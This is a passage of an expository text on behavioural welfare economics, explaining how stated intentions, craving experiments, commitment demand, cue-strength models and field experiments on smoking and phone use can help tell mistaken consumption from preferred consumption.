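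A researcher would have to ask the smoker what she wants to happen, as well as what she thinks will happen, to distinguish the two. The rational addict would say that she wants to smoke in a stressful week, while the cue-triggered smoker would say that she wants to abstain every week but expects to fail in some. This difference exists only in what they say, so an economist who distrusts statements about wishes cannot use it.

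### Combining what people say with what they do

Some measured gaps between statements and choices support economists' distrust of surveys. Méango and colleagues used an American survey in which people under 65 estimated in 2016 how likely they were to be working two years later if they were in good health and if they were in poor health. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect of poor health on what people actually did in 2018 was smaller, though it was greater for people in their fifties than for those close to retirement age. But other studies have found that carefully designed questions predict real choices reasonably well.

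Actual choices are imperfect evidence too, because people in different circumstances also differ in other ways. Méango and colleagues propose using people's stated intentions to correct for this, without assuming they are accurate. One job-seeker might report a 90 percent chance of accepting a job at any wage, while another reports 90 percent at a high wage and 10 percent at a low one. Both may exaggerate, but their answers still show that the second cares more about pay.

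In their method, $D$ is 1 if a person makes a particular choice and 0 otherwise, $X$ is the circumstance whose effect the researcher wants to know, and $P$ is the list of probabilities that the person reported. The share of the whole population who would make the choice in circumstance $x$ is

$$\mu(x)=\int E[D\mid X=x,\,P=p]\,dF_P(p)$$

The researcher groups people who gave the same answers, finds how often those in circumstance $x$ made the choice within each group, and averages these rates, weighting each group by its share of the population. This requires that the answers capture every hidden trait that affects both a person's circumstances and her choice, and that each group includes some people in circumstance $x$.

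An invented example shows how the correction could work for cues. In a group of smokers trying to quit, half live near a bar and half live far from one. A survey taken beforehand divides the group into two types of equal size.

| | Steady | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of smoking near a bar | 10 percent | 60 percent |
| Stated chance of smoking far from a bar | 10 percent | 10 percent |
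| Share who smoke near a bar | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| Share who smoke far from a bar | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Share of people living near a bar | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| Share of people living far from a bar | 80 percent | 20 percent |

The stated answers imply that living near a bar raises the probability of smoking by 25 points on average. Comparing behaviour gives a similar estimate of 24 points, since 34 percent of those near a bar smoke and 10 percent of the others do. The first estimate is too high because the sensitive smokers exaggerate the effect in their answers, and the second because disproportionately many of them live near bars. The true effect is 15 points, since 25 percent would smoke if everyone lived near a bar and 10 percent would if no one did.

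Researchers often have one survey of intentions and another of behaviour, and cannot match the people in them. Méango and colleagues show that the two surveys together then give only a range for the effect. In the retirement study, their combined estimates were close to those from actual choices alone. They conclude that, if their assumptions hold, the gap between what people said and what they did caused more error in that study than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people did.

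For the smoker, this method could show how much a cue increases smoking, which would help someone decide whether to restrict advertising. It would not show that the additional cigarettes are mistakes, because a cue such as being in a bar might also make smoking more enjoyable. The method also cannot judge people's behaviour against their stated intention to abstain, because it allows for their statements to be wrong.

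Other methods of combining statements with choices assume a cause for any difference between them. Méango and colleagues cite work by Van der Klaauw and by Wiswall and Zafar that attributes the difference to biased information. On that assumption, a woman who planned to abstain and then smoked had misjudged what abstaining would be like. Bernheim and Rangel's proposal would instead attribute her smoking to a cue.

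## Evidence from craving experiments and paid commitment

If a smoker intends on Sunday to abstain but smokes on Thursday, her intention does not show what state she was in when she smoked. In 2004, Bernheim and Rangel proposed two further kinds of auxiliary data. One is any measure that distinguishes choices made in the hot mode from those made in the cold mode. The other is people's willingness to commit themselves or avoid cues, which depends on how likely they think a mistake is and how much it would harm them.

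### Changing the state and keeping the options

Researchers can change the state of a patient in treatment for heroin addiction without changing her options. Many patients take buprenorphine, a substitute drug whose effects peak within about two hours. In *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin* (2002), Giordano, Bickel and colleagues used it to study how withdrawal affects patience. Thirteen patients, dependent on opioids for about 12 years on average, took five days' worth of buprenorphine at once. This prevents withdrawal for about four days, so they had mild symptoms by the fifth. Over eight weeks, each patient answered questions in four sessions before taking the next dose and in four sessions two hours after it.

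Each question offered a choice between some money or heroin now and a larger amount after a delay of one week to 25 years. Giordano and colleagues fitted the hyperbolic formula described earlier, $1/(1+kt)$, to the answers. Under this formula, a reward loses half its value at a delay of $1/k$.

| Reward | Half its value gone, after a dose | Half its value gone, in withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 62 weeks | 33 weeks |
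| Heroin worth 1,000 dollars | 21 weeks | 12 weeks |

With these figures, the formula values 1,000 dollars a year away at about 544 dollars after a dose and 388 dollars in withdrawal.

Withdrawal made the patients less willing to wait for money as well as for heroin. They discounted heroin two to three times as fast as money, and Giordano and colleagues point out that they would have discounted the two equally if they had been thinking of the heroin that money buys. The result therefore looks more like a general loss of patience than like Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, which makes a person use one particular drug.

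The rewards were hypothetical, and the researchers asked patients to answer as they would have before treatment or while using heroin. Another 13 people dropped out or failed to stay off opioids. They resembled the rest in age and history of use, but because the experiment required abstinence, it lost some of the people whose mistakes matter most.

*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment with real choices that the same six researchers also ran. Thirteen abstinent heroin addicts, again on buprenorphine, chose between various sums of cash and an extra dose to be received five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. The median patient valued the delayed dose at 35 dollars just after a dose, and at 60 dollars when craving. Craving patients valued an extra dose right away at a median of 75 dollars. Kőszegi and Rabin attribute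 an experiment of this kind to the 2002 paper, but their description, with real money and real drugs, fits the later one.

This experiment is closer to what Bernheim and Rangel asked for. The patient chose in two different states, but the extra dose, its date and the withdrawal she would be experiencing by then were the same in both. Someone with stable tastes and accurate expectations would have named the same price both times.

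Studies of smokers have given less consistent results. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes an experiment by Field and colleagues in which 13 hours without nicotine made smokers less patient about both cigarettes and money. Yi and Landes found that 24 hours without nicotine made smokers less patient about money but not about cigarettes. The wider literature is also mixed, according to another review, *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*. If a whole day of deprivation sometimes leaves a smoker's impatience for cigarettes unchanged, an economist could not use that impatience to tell whether she is in the hot mode.

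### What a higher price under craving could mean

The difference between 35 and 60 dollars has at least three explanations, and they disagree about which price to trust.

| Explanation | Price that reflects her preferences | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast: after a dose, she underestimates how much she will want the next one | 60 dollars, or more | She predicts that she will offer less in five days than she then offers |
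| Change of taste: she cares more about the drug, including future doses, while she craves it | Both, each for its own moment | She predicts her later offer correctly, but still offers less now |
| Error under craving: the craving inflates the benefit she expects | 35 dollars | The dose brings her less relief or pleasure than she expected while craving |

The researchers concluded that addicts who are not in withdrawal underestimate how strongly it will affect them. The price of 75 dollars for an immediate dose is closer to the forecast that patients made while craving, which seems to support this conclusion. But patients were also craving when they named that price, so if craving distorts their judgement, the price is distorted too and cannot serve as the true value of a dose.

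If the researchers are right, the experiment is evidence against Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that addicts understand their own susceptibility, because people with years of experience misjudged a state they had been in many times. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that 16-year-olds who have never been addicted might make the same error when deciding whether to start smoking.

The prices also show that these patients were not in Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, in which a person uses the drug whatever it costs, because the craving patients would give up a dose for enough cash. They behaved more as Loewenstein's theory predicts: they wanted the drug more but still responded to price. However, mild withdrawal in a clinic differs from a chance encounter with a dealer, and the experiment changed the patients' bodily state rather than the cues around them.

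### What 10 dollars reveals

A choice to commit takes place before the craving, so it shows how a person in the cold mode regards her own lapses. Let $p$ be the chance of a lapse, as the invented smoker sees it on Sunday, and let $L$ be the loss in dollars that she expects from one. A clinic that removes the risk and changes nothing else is worth $pL$ to her. If she pays 10 dollars, then

$$pL\ge 10 \qquad\text{so}\qquad L\ge\frac{10}{p}$$

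If she believes the chance is 20 percent, she values avoiding a lapse at 50 dollars or more. If she believes it is 5 percent, the figure is at least 200 dollars, and at 40 percent it is at least 25. The payment puts a lower bound on the product of the believed risk and the loss, but doesn't identify either one separately. To find the product itself, the clinic would have to keep raising its price until she refuses.

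Her record of 20 lapses in 100 weeks does not solve the problem, because it gives her actual risk rather than the risk she had in mind. Suppose she believes the risk is 5 percent. An economist who used the 20 percent from her record would conclude that a lapse costs her at least 50 dollars, a quarter of the right figure. The heroin experiment suggests that this error could be common, since people who are not craving may underestimate their future cravings. An economist needs a separate measure of beliefs, such as the probability of smoking that she states before she hears the clinic's offer. Field experiments can collect both beliefs and choices.

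Efforts to avoid cues provide similar information. In the earlier one-week example of Bernheim and Rangel's model, the smoker stayed at home instead of going to the party. She gave up 2 units of enjoyment to lower the risk of a mistake by 20 percentage points, so a mistake must do her at least 10 units of harm. She turned down rehabilitation, which would have removed the remaining 20 points of risk but required her to give up 5 more units, so the harm must be no more than 25. The true figure was 15. An economist could narrow the range by varying the price of rehabilitation, but would again have to know what she believed about the risk in each place. The economist would also have to be sure that she stayed at home to avoid the cigarettes, and not because she didn't want company.

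Neither calculation shows that the lapse would be a mistake, because a present-biased smoker who foresees her lapses would also pay. For her, $L$ is the loss according to her preferences on Sunday.

### Choosing menus when temptation strikes at random

In economic theory, a menu is a set of options from which a person will choose later. The clinic replaces a menu that contains smoking and abstaining with one that contains only abstaining. *A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation* (Chatterjee and Krishna, 2009) models people who choose a menu knowing that an "alter ego", which appears at random, may make the later choice. The alter ego has much the same role as the hot mode, but it has its own preferences.

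Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, analysed a more general version, the random Strotz model, in which any number of temptations may strike. If the number is finite, the value of a menu $M$ is

$$V(M)=\sum_w \mu(w)\max_{x\in B_w(M)}u(x)$$

Here $u$ represents her preferences when she chooses the menu. Each $w$ is a set of desires she might have later, and $\mu(w)$ is the probability that she will have them. The set $B_w(M)$ contains the options in menu $M$ that she would like best if she had desires $w$. She expects to follow her later desires but judges the result by her present preferences.

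When the menu contains only smoking and abstaining, the clinic is worth $p$ times the difference in $u$, the same product as before. But Dekel and Lipman prove that a complete set of choices between menus fits only one random Strotz model, including the chance of each temptation. This is possible because their menus can contain lotteries.

Suppose the clinic could also decide whether she smokes that week by a random draw, with a chance of smoking that the clinic sets. She compares the draw with choosing for herself. If she expects a 20 percent chance of smoking when free to choose, she will prefer the draw when its chance of smoking is 10 percent and her freedom when it is 30 percent. The chance at which she switches is her believed risk. The size of the loss from smoking does not affect the switching point, because the draw and free choice have the same possible outcomes. If she switches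 at 20 percent and would pay at most 10 dollars to rule out smoking, a lapse is as bad for her as losing 50 dollars.

No clinic would hand out cigarettes by lottery, but a researcher could try the method with chocolate. The method also assumes that a cigarette the clinic assigns is as bad for her as one she lights in a weak moment, and that resisting temptation does not itself make her worse off.

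Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation drops the assumption that resisting is free. In their model a menu is worth

$$V(M)=\max_{x\in M}\,[u(x)+v(x)]-\max_{y\in M}v(y)$$

where $v$ measures how tempting each option is. Suppose that abstaining is worth 50 dollars more than smoking according to $u$, and that smoking is 10 dollars more tempting according to $v$. She abstains, because 50 is more than 10, but resisting costs her 10 dollars. She would therefore pay up to 10 dollars for the clinic even though she never smokes.

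Dekel and Lipman prove that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's model also fits a random Strotz model, as well as infinitely many versions of Gul and Pesendorfer's model in which the temptation varies at random. The smokers below would all pay at most 10 dollars for the clinic, and they could also rank every other menu the same way.

| Smoker | Weeks in which she smokes, out of 100 | Average weekly loss from lapses | Average weekly cost of resisting |
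|---|---|---|---|
| Always resists, at a cost of 10 dollars | 0 | 0 dollars | 10 dollars |
| Gives in to an overwhelming temptation 1 week in 10; otherwise resists, at a cost of about 5.56 dollars | 10 | 5 dollars | 5 dollars |
| Never resists, but is tempted only 1 week in 5 | 20 | 10 dollars | 0 dollars |

An economist who sees only who buys commitment cannot tell whether the buyers would otherwise have smoked. He can separate the models if he also sees what people do when they have not committed. The invented smoker smokes in 20 weeks out of 100, so if a lapse costs her 50 dollars, her lapses cost an average of 10 dollars a week, which accounts for all of the 10 dollars she would pay to commit. If she would pay up to 14 dollars, the effort of resisting in the other 80 weeks could account for the remaining 4.

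This method works only if people correctly anticipate their own behaviour, which Dekel and Lipman add as an assumption. A smoker who never resists but wrongly expects to lapse in 28 weeks out of 100 would also pay 14 dollars.

### Varying the strength of a cue

Menu theory infers temptation from choices made in advance. Pennesi (2020), in *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, instead combines choices made at the moment of temptation with a fact that is not a choice, the physical strength of the cue. A researcher can measure the size of a poster or the loudness of a song. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the cue, from 0 for no cue to 1 for the strongest that a person can distinguish. Her utility at the moment of choice is

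$$u_\theta=(1-\varphi(\theta))\,u+\varphi(\theta)\,v$$

The function $u$ describes her cold preferences and $v$ her hot ones. The weight $\varphi$ goes from 0 to 1 as the cue gets stronger, without ever falling.

Choices without a cue reveal $u$, and choices under the strongest cue reveal $v$. Choices in between reveal the weight. Suppose that abstaining is worth 10 dollars more than smoking to the cold smoker, while smoking is worth 30 dollars more than abstaining to the hot one. A researcher puts up a medium-sized cigarette poster and finds that she needs a payment of $m$ dollars to be indifferent between the two. Then

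$$(1-\varphi)\times 10-\varphi\times 30+m=0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varphi=\frac{m+10}{40}$$

If she needs 10 dollars, the poster gives her hot preferences half the weight.

The arithmetic assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states. Pennesi proves that without some common unit, the data still identify how she ranks the options in each state, but determine the odds $\varphi/(1-\varphi)$ only up to a constant multiple. The theorem also requires at least three options. The hot and cold preferences must agree on which of the three is best and rank the other two differently.

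Data can refute the model, which is an advantage over theories that fit any behaviour. Under the model, a person may switch from one option to another as a cue gets stronger, but she will not switch back as it gets stronger still. If the smoker abstains with no poster, smokes after seeing a small one and abstains again after seeing a huge one, the model is wrong about her. Three cue strengths and two options are enough for the test.

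In a special case of the model, the weight jumps from 0 to 1 when the cue passes a threshold. This is close to Bernheim and Rangel's theory for a single week, although in their theory chance and the person's way of life determine which cues she meets. In Pennesi's model, unlike theirs, a smoker in the hot state still has preferences, so a large enough payment could stop her from smoking.

Under the model, an observer can also easily misread a response to advertising. Pollay and colleagues estimated that teenagers are three times as responsive to cigarette advertisements as adults. Pennesi objects that this would show greater sensitivity to cues only if teenagers had the same hot and cold preferences as adults. A teenager might give the advertisement no more weight than an adult does, but like the advertised brand much more in the hot state.

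Identifying a person's hot preferences does not show that they are mistaken. In one of Pennesi's examples, a picture of a starving child prompts a donation, which few people would call an error. He leaves open whether to judge a person's welfare by her cold preferences or by the combination of hot and cold preferences she acts on.

### Buying too little commitment, or too much

Few people pay for commitment, even among those who say that they want to change. Some may be naive, and others may dislike admitting weakness. But a person who knows that she makes mistakes can also have good reason to refuse. Suppose that in some weeks the smoker really would prefer to smoke, perhaps because of a family crisis. Let $q$ be the chance of such a week and $G$ what she loses if the clinic stops her. The clinic is then worth

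$$pL-qG$$

Suppose a woman trying to quit smoking has a 15 percent chance each week of lapsing by mistake, and each mistaken lapse costs her 50 dollars. Preventing these lapses is worth 7.50 dollars a week to her. But if she also has a 5 percent chance of wanting to smoke, and would lose 60 dollars by being unable to, a clinic that stops her from smoking is worth only 4.50 dollars. She would turn it down at 10 dollars, even though three quarters of her lapses are mistakes. Low demand for commitment is therefore weak evidence that mistakes are rare.

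Other people may buy commitment in error. A smoker who would lose 50 dollars from a lapse, and who thinks the risk is 40 percent when it is really 10, would pay up to 20 dollars for something worth 5. Researchers could detect such pessimism by withholding the commitment from randomly chosen buyers and counting how often they lapse. A smoker who has just told a researcher that she wants to quit may also accept the offer to please the researcher or to seem consistent. Researchers can check for this by also offering the opposite commitment, such as a contract that penalises her for abstaining. Nobody who is trying to quit should want it, so people who accept both offers are probably confused or being polite.

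Careless answers can make people appear to want commitment when they don't. Suppose commitment is worth nothing to each of 100 smokers. Half of them overstate its value by 4 dollars, so they write 4. The other half would understate it by 4 dollars, but the form doesn't accept negative numbers, so they write 0. The average answer is 2 dollars, and 50 of the smokers appear willing to buy commitment at a price of 1 dollar.

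Noise can also make consistent preferences look unstable. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, re-examined 747 experiments in which people both chose between gambles and put a value on them. In 70 to 80 percent of the experiments, people chose the safer gamble more often than their valuations implied, which many researchers had taken as a sign that the two methods do not measure the same stable preference. But if both kinds of answer are noisy, some mismatch is expected, and 80 to 90 percent of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences. A more powerful test, which linked each person's choices and valuations and assumed that tastes and noise follow a normal distribution, rejected stability in about 80 percent of 84 groups of data. The deviations went in no consistent direction.

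A smoker who says commitment is worth 12 dollars to her and then refuses it at 10 may thus have given two noisy answers about one preference. The heroin experiment is less open to this objection because patients valued the dose in the same way in both states. Its main statistical weakness is its small sample of 13 participants.

### Pupils and brain activity

Bodily measures help confirm what state a person is in when she chooses. Opioids shrink the pupils and withdrawal enlarges them. Giordano and colleagues found that the average pupil measurement was 5.0 after a dose and 5.8 in withdrawal, while patients' ratings of their symptoms rose from 2.4 to 3.6. The pupil measurements show that the treatment worked even if patients exaggerated how they felt, but not which of a patient's two prices is right, because a patient in withdrawal has large pupils whether or not she is making a mistake.

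Brain measurements could reveal more about how a person reached a decision. Pennesi cites McClure and colleagues, who observed activity in the limbic system when people considered immediate rewards and in the lateral prefrontal cortex when they considered delayed ones. This fits the idea of competing hot and cold processes. But a person with good reason to take an immediate reward also has to consider it, so limbic activity alone does not indicate an error. The experiments that separated wanting from liking in rats come closer to identifying errors.

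Zhu (2026) explains in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* that neural data can distinguish between two models that fit the same choices but predict different brain signals. However, no measurement determines which preferences should count as the person's own.

Even an observer who has settled that question would find it hard to count mistakes with a scanner. Suppose that some signal accompanies 90 percent of mistaken cigarettes and 20 percent of deliberate ones, and that it appears in 12 of the smoker's 20 lapses. If $n$ of the lapses are mistakes, then

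$$0.9n+0.2(20-n)=12$$

and $n$ is about 11. But to learn the rates of 90 and 20 percent, researchers would first need a large set of cigarettes that they had already sorted into mistakes and preferences by some other method.

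## Field experiments on smoking and phone use

Economists have combined several of these kinds of evidence in single experiments. They ask people to predict their own behaviour, pay randomly chosen participants to change it, record what everyone does, and fit a structural model to the results. One experiment studied smokers and another phone users.

### Paying smokers to abstain

When governments assess a tobacco policy, they often subtract the pleasure smokers lose by quitting from the health benefits. If smokers misjudge themselves, the lost pleasure should count for less. To measure these misjudgements, Levy and White (2017) registered a field experiment, *Estimating Biased Beliefs in Cigarette Smoking Cessation*, which ran from March to June of that year. They published the full study with Frank Chaloupka in 2019 as *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation*.

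An early summary, *Estimating Biased Beliefs in Smoking Cessation* (2018), covers 397 smokers over 12 weeks. In one random week of the first month and one of the third, the researchers offered each smoker a payment of random size for not smoking. In the second month, they paid a treatment group for every week of abstinence. To collect the money, smokers had to report abstaining and pass a saliva test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. They also predicted their own abstinence at several points, with rewards designed to encourage honest answers, and put a value on future payments for abstaining.

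| Observation | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Abstinence at different payments | How strongly smokers respond to money |
| Predicted and actual abstinence at the same payment | Naivety about self-control |
| Abstinence in month 3, with and without payments in month 2 | Habit formation |
| Predictions about month 3, before and after month 2 | Whether smokers understand habit formation |
| The value they put on a future payment for abstaining | The self-control problem they think they have |

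A gap between predictions and behaviour shows that smokers misjudge themselves, and the random payments allow an economist to express the gap in dollars. Let $\hat a(m)$ be the share of smokers who predict that they will abstain for a payment of $m$ dollars, and $a(m)$ the share who do. If they underestimate the pull of smoking by $k$ dollars, they behave as if the payment were $k$ dollars smaller than it is:

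$$a(m)=\hat a(m-k)$$

Suppose 40 percent of people predict that they will abstain without payment, and 60 percent predict that they will abstain for 20 dollars. If only 40 percent abstain when offered 20 dollars, then $k$ is 20.

The smokers in the experiment expected to abstain almost twice as often as they did. The researchers estimated that 55 percent of them were naive about their future self-control problems. The summary gives no margins of error, and the 2019 paper has a different figure for naivety.

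The payments in month 2 made smokers more likely to abstain later, which is evidence of habit formation. But the smokers expected no such effect beforehand, and afterwards they believed it had been slightly negative. The researchers attribute this to projection bias, the tendency to assume that future tastes will resemble present ones. A smoker in withdrawal may expect the feeling to last. Projection bias is a separate cause of smoking too much, because someone who does not expect abstinence to become easier will undervalue the first week of it, even if cues never make her smoke against her will.

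The value a smoker puts on a future payment shows whether she thinks she has a self-control problem. Suppose a smoker expects to abstain with a probability of 80 percent, or 90 percent if someone pays her 10 dollars to do so. With the offer, she expects to earn 9 dollars on average. If she has no self-control problem, the offer is worth slightly less than that to her, because in some weeks she will earn the money by giving up a cigarette she wanted. If these cigarettes are worth 5 dollars to her on average, the offer is worth 8.50 dollars.

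Now suppose that on Sunday she believes temptation will make her overvalue smoking by 50 dollars. The payment prevents smoking in an extra 10 weeks out of 100, so the offer is worth a further 0.1 × 50 = 5 dollars to her, or 13.50 in total. If she turns down 13 dollars in cash for an offer that pays her 9 on average, she probably wants the incentive for its effect on her behaviour.

### Paying phone users to cut down

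*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) used similar methods to study the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on Android phones. American adults were recruited through advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Of the 26,101 people who clicked, 2,126 reached random assignment and 1,933 are in the main analysis. Their average age was 34, and 67 percent had a college degree, compared with 30 percent of American adults. At the start they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the six apps.

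The experiment ran from March to July 2020. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers assigned two treatments independently of each other:

- **Bonus.** A quarter of participants could earn 2.50 dollars for each hour by which they reduced their use of the six apps over three weeks, up to 150 dollars. They learned of the bonus three weeks before it began.
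- **Limit.** About 60 percent could set daily time limits for each app, and any change took effect the next day. Once someone reached a limit, most versions let her ask for more time, either immediately or after a delay of up to 20 minutes. One version allowed no extension.

The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. People who had received it still spent 19 minutes a day less on the apps than the others in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Setting limits was optional, but 89 percent of those who had the option chose limits that would have restricted their earlier use. Having the option reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

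### From minutes to dollars

To interpret these results, Allcott and colleagues assumed that people find the apps more attractive at the moment of use than they do in advance. In the simpler version of their model, a person uses the apps for $x$ hours a day, where

$$x=\frac{\xi+\zeta s+\gamma-c}{b}$$

Here $\xi$ is her underlying taste for the apps, $s$ is her stock of past use, and $\zeta$ is how much that stock adds to the value of using them now. The cost of an hour is $c$, normally zero. Temptation, $\gamma$, is the extra value in dollars per hour that the apps have at the moment of use. The slope $b$ is how quickly the value of another hour falls as she spends more time on them. When she predicts her own use, she replaces $\gamma$ with the temptation she expects, $\tilde\gamma$, and naivety is the difference between the two.

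Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything but the treatment, so each comparison isolates one unknown:

1. The bonus raises the cost of an hour by 2.50 dollars and should therefore reduce use by $2.50/b$. The observed reduction was 55.9 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so $b$ is about 2.68.
2. If the limits remove all temptation, they should reduce use by $\gamma/b$. They reduced it by 24.3 minutes in the first three weeks, so $\gamma$ is 2.68 × 24.3/60, or about 1.09 dollars an hour.
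3. People without the bonus or limits should underestimate their use by $(\gamma-\tilde\gamma)/b$. They did so by 6.1 minutes a day, which makes $\gamma-\tilde\gamma$ about 0.27 dollars an hour.

Participants thus expected a temptation of about 0.82 dollars an hour, underestimating the actual temptation by a quarter. They made this error repeatedly, although their use was fairly steady and the researchers reminded them of their past use before asking for a prediction. They could also earn 1 or 5 dollars for a prediction within 15 minutes of their actual use. Those offered 5 dollars neither predicted nor used less than those offered 1, which suggests that participants were not predicting low figures to turn the reward into an incentive to cut down.

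The third step attributes the whole prediction error to naivety about temptation. A person who forgets how many short visits she makes to Facebook would also predict too little use, and the model would classify her as naive.

### What the bonus shows about habits

If people had no habits, their use would have returned to normal as soon as the bonus ended. In the model, the stock of past use at the start of the next three-week period is

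$$s_{t+1}=\rho(s_t+x_t)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the stock that survives. Write $\lambda$ for $\zeta/b$, the amount by which one more unit of stock raises use. The two reductions observed after the bonus then satisfy

$$19.2=\lambda\rho\times55.9$$

$$12.3=\lambda\,(\rho\times19.2+\rho^2\times55.9)$$

The solution is $\rho \approx 0.30$ and $\lambda \approx 1.15$. Cutting use by an hour a day for three weeks therefore reduces use by about 20 minutes a day over the next three weeks.

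The weeks before the bonus provide a different test of whether people take their habits into account when they decide what to do. Someone who does would start cutting down early to make the money easier to earn later. With full attention to habits, the model implies an early reduction of 16.1 minutes a day. In the second half of the waiting period, the reduction was about 2 minutes and not statistically distinguishable from zero. It was larger in the first half, although planning ahead should make it larger in the second.

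The participants nevertheless understood habit formation. They predicted that the bonus would reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the true figure, and that part of the reduction would last. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people can know about a habit and still ignore it when making choices. The smokers made a different error, since they did not expect a period of abstinence to help them at all.

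### What the demand for limits shows

On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. About 58 percent would give up some money, and 20 percent would give up more than $10.

The payment can be converted into a perceived temptation. A person who expects a temptation of $\tilde\gamma$ expects to spend $\tilde\gamma/b$ hours a day more than she would like. The first of these extra minutes does her almost no harm, because she nearly wanted it anyway, and the last costs her $\tilde\gamma$ dollars an hour. The average loss is half of that, so removing the temptation for 21 days is worth

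$$21\times\frac{\tilde\gamma^2}{2b}$$

Setting this equal to 4.20 dollars gives a $\tilde\gamma$ of about 1.04 dollars an hour. The predictions gave 0.82, so two quite different kinds of evidence give similar estimates. The calculation ignores habits and assumes people expect the limits to remove all temptation.

Allcott and colleagues give three reasons to think that confusion and a wish to please the researchers explain little of the demand for limits. Participants kept their limits for weeks, and 78 percent still had effective limits in the final period. The values they put on the bonus imply that they perceived even larger self-control problems than the limits suggest. Those who valued the limits most tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down.

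The main estimates, with 95 percent confidence intervals, are as follows.

| Observation | Minutes a day | Quantity it identifies | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction during the bonus | 55.9 (50.3 to 61.7) | Slope, $b$ | 2.68 (2.43 to 2.98) |
| Reduction in the first three weeks after the bonus | 19.2 (13.7 to 24.7) | Effect of the stock on use, $\lambda$ | 1.15 (0.61 to 3.31) |
| Reduction in the next three weeks | 12.3 (6.5 to 18.1) | Persistence of the stock, $\rho$ | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.49) |
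| Underestimate of future use | 6.1 (4.5 to 7.7) | Naivety, $\gamma-\tilde\gamma$ | 0.27 dollars an hour (0.20 to 0.35) |
| Reduction from limits | 24.3 (20.4 to 28.1) | Temptation, $\gamma$ | 1.09 dollars an hour (0.88 to 1.30) |

### How much phone use is due to self-control problems

Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, people would use the six apps for 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31 percent. About half of this is the effect of the limits. The rest comes from habit formation, because the time a person spends on the apps today makes them more attractive tomorrow. If temptation disappeared permanently, the stock of past use would shrink until use had fallen by

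$$\frac{\gamma}{b}\times\frac{1}{1-\lambda\rho/(1-\rho)}$$

The first factor is 24.3 minutes and the second is about 1.96.

The second factor is much less certain than the first. If we change only $\rho$, from the lower end of its confidence interval to the upper end, the total rises from 39 to 75 minutes a day, or from 26 to 49 percent of use.

The model's assumptions about habits also conflict with the data. They imply that the effect of the limits should have grown as people's stock of past use shrank, from 24 minutes a day in the first three-week period to about 41 in the fourth. The effect instead declined slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits and to payments. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, the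 16 percent reduction that the limits produced is more reliable than the other half of the estimate, which remains a prediction.

Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. Since many people could extend their limits, some temptation probably remained. If the limits removed only half of it, the true value of $\gamma$ would be twice as high. Alternative methods gave values between about 1 and 3 dollars an hour. Weighting the sample to resemble American adults more closely also raised the estimated effect of self-control problems.

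A time limit can block phone use that a person would endorse, such as a long conversation with a friend on a bad day, and the model would count those minutes as temptation. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. About half of the time people saved with limits went to other apps on the same phone.

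Participants vary widely around this average. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for about a quarter of them, and for more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Both treatments improved survey measures of addiction and well-being two to three times as much among people who had wanted to restrict their use, or had reported more signs of addiction, as among other participants. This is some evidence that the treatments prevented use that people did not want, because the people keenest to cut down should not have gained the most if they preferred the extra time.

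### A steady pull or an occasional error

In the phone model, temptation is equally strong every day, much like present bias, whereas Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode occurs only occasionally. Allcott and colleagues leave cues and automatic behaviour to future research.

Three-week averages cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose one user spends 24 minutes more on her phone each day than she wants to, while another spends only as long as she wants for six days and then 170 minutes too long on the seventh. Both average about 24 unwanted minutes a day. If both expect an average of only 18, they have the same prediction gap, and limits that prevented the excess would reduce their average use by the same amount.

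The phone estimates imply that a tax of $1.09 an hour would reduce use to the amount people would choose in advance. If the excess use instead came from a hot mode, the tax would not reduce use on days when people were in that mode, and it would discourage use they wanted on other days.

Responses to larger payments could help distinguish the two accounts. In the following invented example, smokers predict their abstinence at five payment levels. In the first account, they underestimate a steady urge to smoke by 20 dollars. In the second, they fail to foresee that a cue will make them smoke in half the weeks, whatever the payment.

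| Payment for a week's abstinence | Share who predict abstaining | Share who abstain: steady pull | Share who abstain: occasional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 40 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| 20 dollars | 60 percent | 40 percent | 30 percent |
| 40 dollars | 80 percent | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| 60 dollars | 100 percent | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| 80 dollars | 100 percent | 100 percent | 50 percent |

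With no payment, the two accounts imply the same behaviour. As the payment rises, it eventually outweighs a steady temptation, but occasional errors continue. A fairly small daily risk is enough to produce these errors, because a smoker with a 10 percent chance of entering the hot mode each day has only a 48 percent chance of going a week without entering it.

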